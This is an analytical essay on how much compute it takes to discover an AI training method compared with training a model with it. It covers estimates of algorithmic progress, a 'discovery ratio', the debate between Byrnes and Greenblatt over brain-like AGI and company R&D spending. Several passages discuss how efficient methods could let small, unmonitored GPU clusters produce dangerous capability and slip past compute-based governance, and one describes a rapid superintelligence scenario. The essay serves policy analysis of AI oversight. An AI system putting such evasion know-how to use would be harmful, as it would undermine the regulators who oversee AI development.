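# Compute needed to discover an AI algorithm versus compute needed to train with it

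## Two compute costs: finding a method and training with it

AI developers use computing power both to find a training method that works and to train a model with it, and the two can require very different amounts. Suppose a new method yields a capable model on ten GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs). The researchers who found the method may have needed only those ten GPUs, or they may have needed ten thousand, running for years on variants that mostly failed. The finished method would look the same either way. A government that limits access to chips may be unable to detect the ten-GPU run but still able to slow the search that comes before it.

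People in AI use "compute" to mean both an amount of computing work and the capacity of the machines that do it. The two need separate units because one often can't be inferred from the other.

### Training runs and the experiments before them

A neural network, the kind of program behind almost all current AI, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. The final training run produces the finished model. Developers usually do many other runs first, most of them smaller, because nobody can reliably predict from theory which design will learn best.

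Some of these earlier runs are ablations, in which the researcher removes or changes one part of the system and trains again to see what that part contributed. Others search for good hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer chooses and training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. A bad learning rate can make a good idea look useless, so researchers try several. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings takes 125 runs.

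The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips do in bulk. For language models a standard approximation puts the work of a training run at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Capacity has its own unit, FLOP/s, or operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so one H100 at full speed would finish that small model in about 33 hours. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

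According to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 lasted a little over three months and used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Ten A100s working at the same efficiency would need about 650 years to do the same number of operations.

### Why governments look at compute

Of the three technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can copy again, while compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for compute as a policy lever on this contrast. Inspectors can detect a large cluster because thousands of chips in one building draw a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, regulators can measure how much computing a chip does, and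 very few companies can make the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated nearly all the leading-edge ones. The count doesn't show where every chip ended up, and Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Detection also works only at scale, since a modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts and ten of them use only as much power as ten microwave ovens.

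Algorithmic progress makes it harder to govern AI through compute, because better methods need less compute for the same result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to such governance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a legal threshold on training compute has to keep falling to catch the same dangerous capability, and that clusters too small for anyone to monitor become able to produce that capability. In the extreme case, a single consumer GPU would be enough. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), expects a future kind of AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with very little compute.

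But researchers have to run experiments to develop and check better methods, so limiting compute might also slow the progress that undermines the restriction, as Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The size of the slowdown depends on how much compute the experiments need.

### How fast the training requirement falls

Published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from about 3× to about 60×, partly because the lowest and highest estimates measure different things.

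The low end comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, where the score reflects how well a model predicts the next token. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that links a model's prediction error $L$ to its size and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

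$E$ is the error that no model can remove, and the other constants come from the fit. The "effective" parameters and data are the actual values multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. This factor represents better algorithms, which make a 2023 model behave as if it were larger and had seen more text than a 2015 model of the same actual size. Ho and colleagues calculated from the factor's growth that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The usual figure of "3× a year" comes from this estimate. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not later refinements such as training a model to reason at length before it answers.

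Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. Scher sorted the models by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, in steps of five points. At each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The training compute needed fell 16× per year at the median level. The weighted average over all levels was 57× per year, which Scher rounds to 60×.

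The higher number is sensitive to which data are included. At the 45-point level, a line fitted to a handful of models released within seven months implies a fall of about 30,000× a year. Dropping that level and recomputing the average from Scher's table gives about 25×. A commenter objected that the estimate depended heavily on two models known for heavy use of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44×, with the median still at 16×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

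Scher calls the quantity "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can reach, with less compute, a level that somebody has already reached. It includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Part of the measured fall therefore comes from not counting the compute that someone else used for the larger model.

Later estimates from Epoch AI fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ and relates it to training compute $F$ by $C = k \log F + b$, where $k$ measures how much extra compute helps and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. With $k$ at 0.168, required compute fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year. However, $k$ was estimated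 from only three families of Llama models, and the result ranges from 1× to 50× across those families. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including the later phases, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and warned that the guess might change from day to day.

These rates imply very different waits before a small cluster could match a large training run. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 GPUs, 2,500 times as many as in a ten-GPU cluster. If the chips and the length of the run stay the same, a 3× yearly fall in required compute closes that gap in about seven years, a 10× fall in about three and a half, and a 60× fall in just under two. The highest rate is unreliable for long extrapolations, because five years of it would shrink a run of 10^25 FLOP to about 13 seconds on one H100.

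None of the estimates isolates the effect of new algorithms, either. Byrnes argues that much of the apparent progress comes from better data and distillation. Excluding the Transformer, the network design that took over language modeling after 2017, he estimates the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018 at under 10× in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he is not an expert here, but he gives the example of Nanochat, a small open project that matches the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of computing, against about $43,000 for the original. He splits that 600-fold drop into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips. The split is guesswork, but if it is anywhere near right, the part that researchers had to discover by experimenting with learning algorithms is much smaller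 than the full 600-fold drop.

### The discovery ratio

Discovery compute is all the compute that goes into finding and checking a method before the final run, failures included. If researchers carry out several kinds of experiment, with $n_i$ runs of kind $i$ at a cost of $c_i$ FLOP each, then

$$C_{\text{discovery}} = \sum_i n_i c_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{discovery}}}{C_{\text{final}}}$$

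where $R$ is the discovery ratio.

Suppose a team runs 500 small experiments, each using 1% as much compute as the final run, and then 5 large ones at 30% each to check that the method still works near full size. The small experiments add up to 5 final runs and the large ones to 1.5, so the ratio of discovery compute to training compute is 6.5. The final run is then only about 13% of the project's total compute, even though every experiment was much smaller. A regulator who looked only for big training runs would miss most of the compute.

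If the final run uses ten GPUs for a month, the discovery work takes 65 GPU-months. The same ten GPUs could do it in six and a half months, or 65 GPUs could do it in one month if the experiments do not have to wait for each other's results. In the two cases from the beginning, a year-long search on ten GPUs would use 12 times as much compute as the final run, and one on ten thousand GPUs would use 12,000 times as much.

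The ratio can be high because the final training run is small, even if the search used little compute. If training with a method comes to need only a tenth of the compute, the ratio rises tenfold without any further experiments. A limit on compute applies to the absolute amount, so an ordinary university laboratory may still be able to run a search that uses 1,000 times the compute of a tiny final run.

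For current AI companies, the ratio of discovery compute to training compute seems to be above 1. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research compute at each of three companies, OpenAI and the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The remainder is not all discovery in the strict sense, because it includes work such as generating synthetic training data. Sastry and colleagues had earlier described training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, which might suggest instead that the final run dominates.

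### Four distinctions

Researchers may use more compute to discover a method than the discovery requires, and a limit on compute rules out the discovery only if it is below the required amount. Barnett's 2025 study added up the compute used in experiments reported in papers on new methods. Its totals are a lower bound on what researchers used, since papers leave out most failed attempts, but the discoveries may have required less, because a team short of compute would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. The minimum isn't recorded, so it has to be inferred from experiments on how far researchers can reduce their compute use.

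Some methods take very few total operations to develop but need a lot of hardware at once. Barnett's clearest example is ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips. Testing it used a negligible number of FLOP, but on machines with a combined capacity of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, about as much as 50 H100s. A cap on hardware could have stopped that work, even though a cap on total operations would not have. A long hyperparameter search is the opposite case, since it takes many operations but a few GPUs can finish it given enough time.

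The compute needed to discover a method depends on whether earlier teams' experiments are counted. Suppose one laboratory uses the equivalent of 100 final runs to develop a method and publishes it, and a second uses the equivalent of 2 more to improve it. The second laboratory's ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute is 2, but the ratio for the whole line of work is 102. Barnett's totals include only the paper that introduced each method, not the research it built on. The smaller number is often the relevant one for policy, because a new limit cannot undo research that has already been published.

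Some methods are unpublished, however. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models and found that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first period (late 2022 to late 2023) and their last (mid-2024 to early 2025). Differences between developers were even larger. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others. The measure of a developer's advantage includes data and teacher models as well as methods, so the 61-fold difference overstates the effect of secret algorithms alone, but an outsider would still have to rediscover some of what produces that advantage.

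The first team to reach a capability does not know whether its approach will work. Followers know that the capability is possible and often roughly how to reach it, and they may be able to learn directly from the first team's model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute, but this was possible only because BERT already existed. A rapid fall in the compute needed to catch up is therefore weak evidence of how little compute the first discovery could have taken. Followers also need compute for research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that even those two put most of their research compute into something other than final training runs.

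## Arguments about how much experimenting a brain-like method would need

Large language models (LLMs) give only indirect evidence about a method that nobody has invented yet. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, makes the most detailed argument that training with such a method would take little compute. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI built on learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain rather than on LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group with very little hardware will go from an obscure research program to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Several of his critics accept that a very efficient method may exist but disagree about how many larger and less efficient systems researchers would have to build first.

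### A simple algorithm on a gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. People have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the design can't be very long. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could use it to simulate everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are far more limited.

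One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that a much better algorithm remains to be found. Researchers have built several network designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, that match the Transformer without clearly beating it, and the commenter took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that these designs may share a limit because they share an approach. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, since nobody has tested a working model of the cortex against any of these designs.

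The hardware figures come from an earlier essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often signals cross them and by the work needed to imitate each crossing:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 1\ \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{second}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{signal}} = 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

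Joe Carlsmith, whose report on brain computation Byrnes uses as a starting point, allowed up to ten times as many signals and up to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes prefers the low end because programmers would not have to imitate neurons. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more computation than multiplying two numbers directly, and he guesses, without giving a justification, that implementing the brain's algorithm directly would save a factor of about 100. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and Byrnes gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The median forecaster on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected the requirement to be 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, over 3,000 times what the card can do.

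Byrnes estimates the compute needed for training from the length of a human upbringing. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In *Foom & Doom 1* he reaches a similar figure by assuming 1,000 times less compute than developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. He takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as his reference point, so the brain-like run would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

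He also describes this as training on roughly one consumer GPU for "many months", though at the speed he assumes, an RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed would take 23 days, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

The 2023 estimate is for AGI three years after the method has become widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient. Byrnes therefore expects a run on ten GPUs at the end of a period of improvement, and the estimate does not include how much compute those improvements would take.

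### Work before and after the method looks relevant

Byrnes divides the work into the research before and after a brain-like system becomes clearly relevant to AGI, for instance by doing useful intellectual work that LLMs can't do. He expects getting from that point to superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. He says the forecast scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

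Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, later keeps them near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that most of the effort goes into getting such a system to the level of a skilled person. The same process then takes it further with little extra research, because any obstacle that could stop it above human level would already have stopped it below that level.

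If Byrnes's other numbers are right and each researcher keeps ten H100s busy all year, the thirty person-years of this late stage come to 300 H100-years, or about 10^25 FLOP. That is half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and enough for about 480 full training runs of the brain-like system. Fifteen people could do the work in two years with 150 H100s. So even on Byrnes's assumptions, the discovery ratio could reach the hundreds in the late stage alone, and a startup could still afford the whole effort.

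Byrnes thinks the early stage is the larger one, but it is much harder to estimate, and he gives no figure in person-years. He says that the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced it so far, and that progress depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He expects these researchers to do much of the efficiency work at this stage too, because nobody would wait for a year-long training run to finish if a few months of engineering could shorten it.

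A toy model may need only one GPU for a few hours, but a research field trains a great many of them. A hypothetical thousand researchers who each used one H100 continuously for 15 years would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is 24 times GPT-4's training compute and about 24,000 times that of the final run. A search can therefore use an enormous amount of compute even if no part of it looks large. This is consistent with everything Byrnes claims about the method itself.

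### Cheap runs and the number of runs

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes also argued that if a system needs very little compute to get from random settings to AGI, each test of it also takes little compute, so researchers can try ideas far faster than with LLMs. A failed run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take about three weeks on ten H100s and cost about $13,000 at 2025 prices.

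This is a good argument about the absolute cost of discovery. For the ratio it does nothing. Let $f_i$ be the size of an experiment of kind $i$ as a fraction of the final run, so that $c_i = f_i C_{\text{final}}$. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_i n_i f_i C_{\text{final}}}{C_{\text{final}}} = \sum_i n_i f_i$$

and the size of the final run cancels out. The earlier example of 505 experiments has a ratio of 6.5 whether its final run needs a data center or a gaming PC. What matters is how many experiments the researchers need and how large these have to be relative to the finished system. Cheap runs may even push the ratio up, because people who can afford more experiments tend to do more of them.

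Byrnes describes an older dispute that bears on how many experiments would be needed. One side holds that people working in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that a method can be improved in many small ways, which together are worth orders of magnitude and take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes takes the first side. He considers the history of LLMs weak evidence for it, because he estimates the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018 at under tenfold. He notes that he did not check the case of image recognition.

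That case counts against Byrnes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at an influential AI forecast, quotes measurements by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. They found that a 2019 design could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, with 44 times less training compute. AlexNet had trained in about a week on two gaming GPUs, so experiments needed about as little compute as Byrnes could wish. Thousands of people worked on the problem, and improvements still kept coming for seven years. Most of those people wanted higher accuracy, though, and few were trying to match the 2012 result with less compute. A team that wanted only efficiency might have found the same savings sooner.

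### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most developed reply to Byrnes in a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to find worse versions of the method before the complete one. These versions would lack some of the brain's tricks and waste compute, but he expects developers to run them anyway on the largest clusters they can get, perhaps in combination with LLMs. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

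Greenblatt doesn't think that a simple core would make a brain-like method quick to develop. He says the essentials of a modern LLM could be explained in a 30-page guide, but developing one still took many years of research. The brain also looks much more complicated to him than an LLM.

Byrnes had asked what could hold back progress once a brain-like system was doing impressive things. Greenblatt answers that an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would take a while to bring that down to the brain's level. One commenter puts a human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would mean 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a single training run, or 15 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If efficiency then improved by 3× to 10× a year, in line with the middle estimates for LLMs, closing the thousandfold gap would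 take three to six years.

One full-size run of the early version would use 1,000 times as much compute as the final run of the efficient version, which would greatly raise the discovery ratio. The table gives the cost of discovery for several ratios and sizes of final run, at the commenter's price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025.

| Final training run | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 100,000 |
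|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes) | $130,000 | $13 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (one human lifetime) | $2 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Greenblatt's early version) | $2 billion | $200 billion | $20 trillion |

If the final training run were the size Byrnes describes, a startup could pay for a ratio of discovery compute to training compute of 1,000. If the first AGI were instead an early version of the kind Greenblatt describes, only the largest companies could afford a ratio of 10.

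Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to get from amateur to champion level at chess and Go, and earlier ones played well by copying people. He estimates from the published training curves that reaching a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching the level of a skilled player. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP by 300 gives 6 × 10^24, which is under a third of GPT-4's training compute. If the method needed as little compute as Byrnes thinks, a small group could still train it to a strongly superhuman level.

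Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt sees no reason why developers couldn't add human text to a brain-like method and so get useful results from a worse version of it. Byrnes thinks imitation would make the method worse at learning, because a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and someone who automatically repeated it would understand less. He thinks a mixture of imitation and brain-like learning would probably be no better than an LLM, and his claim about the late stage covers only systems that are better than LLMs. The mixture is therefore not a counterexample to his claim, but this reasoning puts every weaker version into the early stage, and he doesn't estimate how much work that stage would take.

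*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which predates Greenblatt's comment, contains a reply to it about where the first versions would run. Byrnes notes that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or startup might well be the first to find a method that improves much faster with compute. Such a group would probably try to reach human level with the machines it had. This is plausible for a method that already works on those machines. But if the first version needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the group would see only a weak system and might not realize what it had found.

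Greenblatt put the chance at "maybe 3%" for an extreme version of the scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's own range for that transition is zero to two years, so most of it falls outside this extreme version. Greenblatt gave a higher chance, about 10%, that some discovery will produce a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

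### The lifetime and evolution anchors

In a 2020 forecast of when powerful AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra compared the compute needed for AGI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, which she estimated at about 10^41 FLOP. That averages about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second over a billion years. Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP.

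Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had made a similar estimate in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They calculated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would require a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

Cotra used both the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor as guesses at training compute. For a brain-like method, the lifetime anchor corresponds to the final training run, and the evolution anchor corresponds to the search that produced the learning algorithm. Dividing the evolution figure, 10^41 FLOP, by the lifetime figure gives a discovery ratio of about 10^17. Nobody could afford a search that large, since 10^41 FLOP is five million billion times the training compute of GPT-4, so if researchers find a brain-like method,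 they will have used a tiny fraction of evolution's compute.

There are good reasons to think that researchers could find a brain-like algorithm with less computation than evolution used. Evolution selected animals for having offspring, and intelligence only sometimes helped with that. Nearly all of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in tiny worms, a stage that researchers don't need to repeat. Mutations are also blind, whereas an engineer can find out why a design failed and change that part, or copy a part that works in a real brain. One commenter suggested that the important ideas may already exist in rats. To get from rats to people, evolution had to supply a bigger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, while a programmer can enlarge a model by changing one number and buying more GPUs. Byrnes replied to another commenter that people designed every large-scale learning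 algorithm so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the Transformer, by thinking and experimenting, and that blind search has done little more than set a few hyperparameters.

The evolution anchor could be too low to serve as an upper limit, though. Shulman and Bostrom described a selection effect in which intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was, because only intelligent beings can ask the question. Evolution might have failed to produce intelligence on many other planets, in which case a typical search would need more compute than evolution used on Earth. Repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which the anchor leaves out because it counts only neural computation.

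Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* drew a different lesson from evolution. Evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to help the animal that carries it, so the brain's algorithm can't have been useless until its last part was in place. It might consist of, say, 20 innovations, each useful alone and hard to find. Researchers would then have a weak AGI after finding a few of them, with a lot of work still ahead. The commenter who made this argument conceded that one innovation might be worth more than all the others together.

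Byrnes replied that every step could be useful to an animal and still produce nothing that improves on LLMs until nearly the end. Another commenter made the same point by comparing the process to building a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Whether researchers would get working results along the way therefore depends on whether they copy the brain or work out its principles one at a time. The search could be long either way, but researchers copying the brain would get little sign that they were close.

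### Undiscovered detail and unsuitable hardware

Some readers thought that Byrnes had underestimated how much there is to find in the brain. One suspected that parts of the brain's algorithm lie outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell and the womb that builds the brain. The same reader noted that the information in DNA is probably compressed, so it looks like noise and may contain more ideas than its length suggests. Byrnes answered that the genes specify this machinery too, and that nobody needs to find the algorithm by reading DNA. He added that an AGI doesn't need the whole algorithm, since it can do without parts such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting.

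Byrnes also expects the details to be easy to fill in. Neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers on how parts of the brain work, and he argues that once someone understands the outline, the rest can be worked out quickly. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. If it happened, researchers would need much less compute, since they could look up answers that they would otherwise have to find by experiment. But a programmer can't learn how strong to make a mechanism in software by reading about it. Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuning of the network's structure and hyperparameters, and he thinks a small team could manage this by trial and error. Each trial takes compute, however. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings, in full-size runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.7 million at 2025 prices.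 That is affordable, but each added setting multiplies the number of runs by five.

Other objections concern the chips. A GPU calculates much faster than it can fetch data from memory, whereas the brain stores information in the same synapses that process it. One commenter argued that FLOP is therefore the wrong measure, and that matching the number of connections a brain uses per second would take 5,000 GPUs, a figure the commenter got from an AI chatbot and hadn't checked. Byrnes reports a more careful version of the objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. It comes from Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brain efficiency and argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, not calculation. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

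Byrnes believes that the amount of useful information in a brain is far smaller. He first put it at 10 gigabytes or less, partly by comparison with what an LLM stores. An RTX 4090 can read that much from memory 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He kept his overall conclusion, though 100 gigabytes does not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He also came to think that a system needs much more room while learning than afterwards, because it has to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false.

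If Cannell is right, a full-size experiment would need hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, even if it used few FLOP in total. Researchers with ten GPUs could still test ideas on smaller models, but they could not confirm that the whole system worked.

### Missing ideas or missing compute

People have wanted to build thinking machines for as long as there have been computers, but no one has found the brain's method. If they lacked compute, cheaper chips will help the next generation of researchers and a chip shortage would hold them back, but more compute may not make much difference if the missing ingredient was ideas.

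The case for compute is old. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* retells the version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the human optic nerve with Stanford's computers at the time. The nerve detected edges at about ten billion operations per second, and the computers were more than a million times slower, a gap that no idea about vision could have made up for. The history of neural networks fits the same pattern, since researchers had multi-layer networks by 1967 but deep learning took off only around 2010. Byrnes himself describes a smaller case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Until 2022, developers trained their language models with the wrong balance of size and data, in part because finding the mistake took a series of very large training runs.

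A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* considered the cost of experimenting with brain-like AGI. A training run with the compute of a human lifetime, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years, which would cut the cost of a hundred runs from $20 million to $3 million. OpenAI used a similar amount of compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, so companies could afford one such run several years ago, but many groups have only recently been able to afford repeated failures. The commenter still put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if current progress stalled.

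As examples of missing ideas, Byrnes cites inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cites causal inference, which confused statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. None of these was held up by a lack of faster computers. He admits that it is rare for a very profitable technology to appear so late and so suddenly.

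A third possible explanation is that the people with the most compute have been using it for something else. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs keep improving with scale, but that if the improvement stopped, they would spend a few months testing proposals they already have. They could then immediately give the best one enough compute, because the data centers already exist. If this is right, the lack of results so far is weak evidence about what a well-funded search would find.

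On Byrnes's account, it is hard to blame a lack of compute for the failure to find a brain-like method so far. If toy models are enough to lead researchers to the method, they have had the necessary hardware for years, and what they lack must be ideas. If the decisive tests instead take runs on the scale of a human lifetime, hardly anyone could have done the search until recently, and the discovery would take more compute than he suggests. The record so far is consistent with both possibilities.

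Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show how a good idea can stay hidden. Mathematicians stood to gain fame and a million-dollar prize by proving it, yet none had done so by 2025. He added that a proof can be hard to find and still look elegant afterwards. But in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

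Byrnes's basic point survives, because the Riemann Hypothesis had a proof despite 167 years of failure to find one. The proof gives less support to his suggestion that such answers may be simple. It first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines. But Lean code includes every small step, so its length is a poor guide to how simple the idea is. Byrnes had also considered the objection that companies would have solved the problem if they had put billions of dollars into it, and replied that they might or might not have. Companies did put billions into AI that can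 do mathematics, and the problem was solved. This weakens his expectation that LLMs will be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI. If they do more of the searching, producing ideas will increasingly take compute.

To check a learning algorithm, researchers have to train a system with it, so every wrong candidate uses compute before they know it is wrong. Mathematical proofs are different because a computer can check them line by line, without anyone having to build something.

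## What AI companies spend on experiments, final runs and researchers

AI companies seldom say how they divide their compute between experiments and final training runs, but outsiders have used leaked documents and stock-market filings to estimate the split at three of them. At all three, final runs took less than a quarter of spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

Denain and Wu (2026) made the comparison in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

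| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Total R&D compute as a multiple of final runs | Discovery ratio at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 | 7.1 |

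The last column gives the discovery ratio in dollars if everything except the final runs counts as discovery.

### How the estimates work

The two Chinese companies reported their total R&D compute spending but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu therefore estimated how many operations each released model had taken to train and converted these into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

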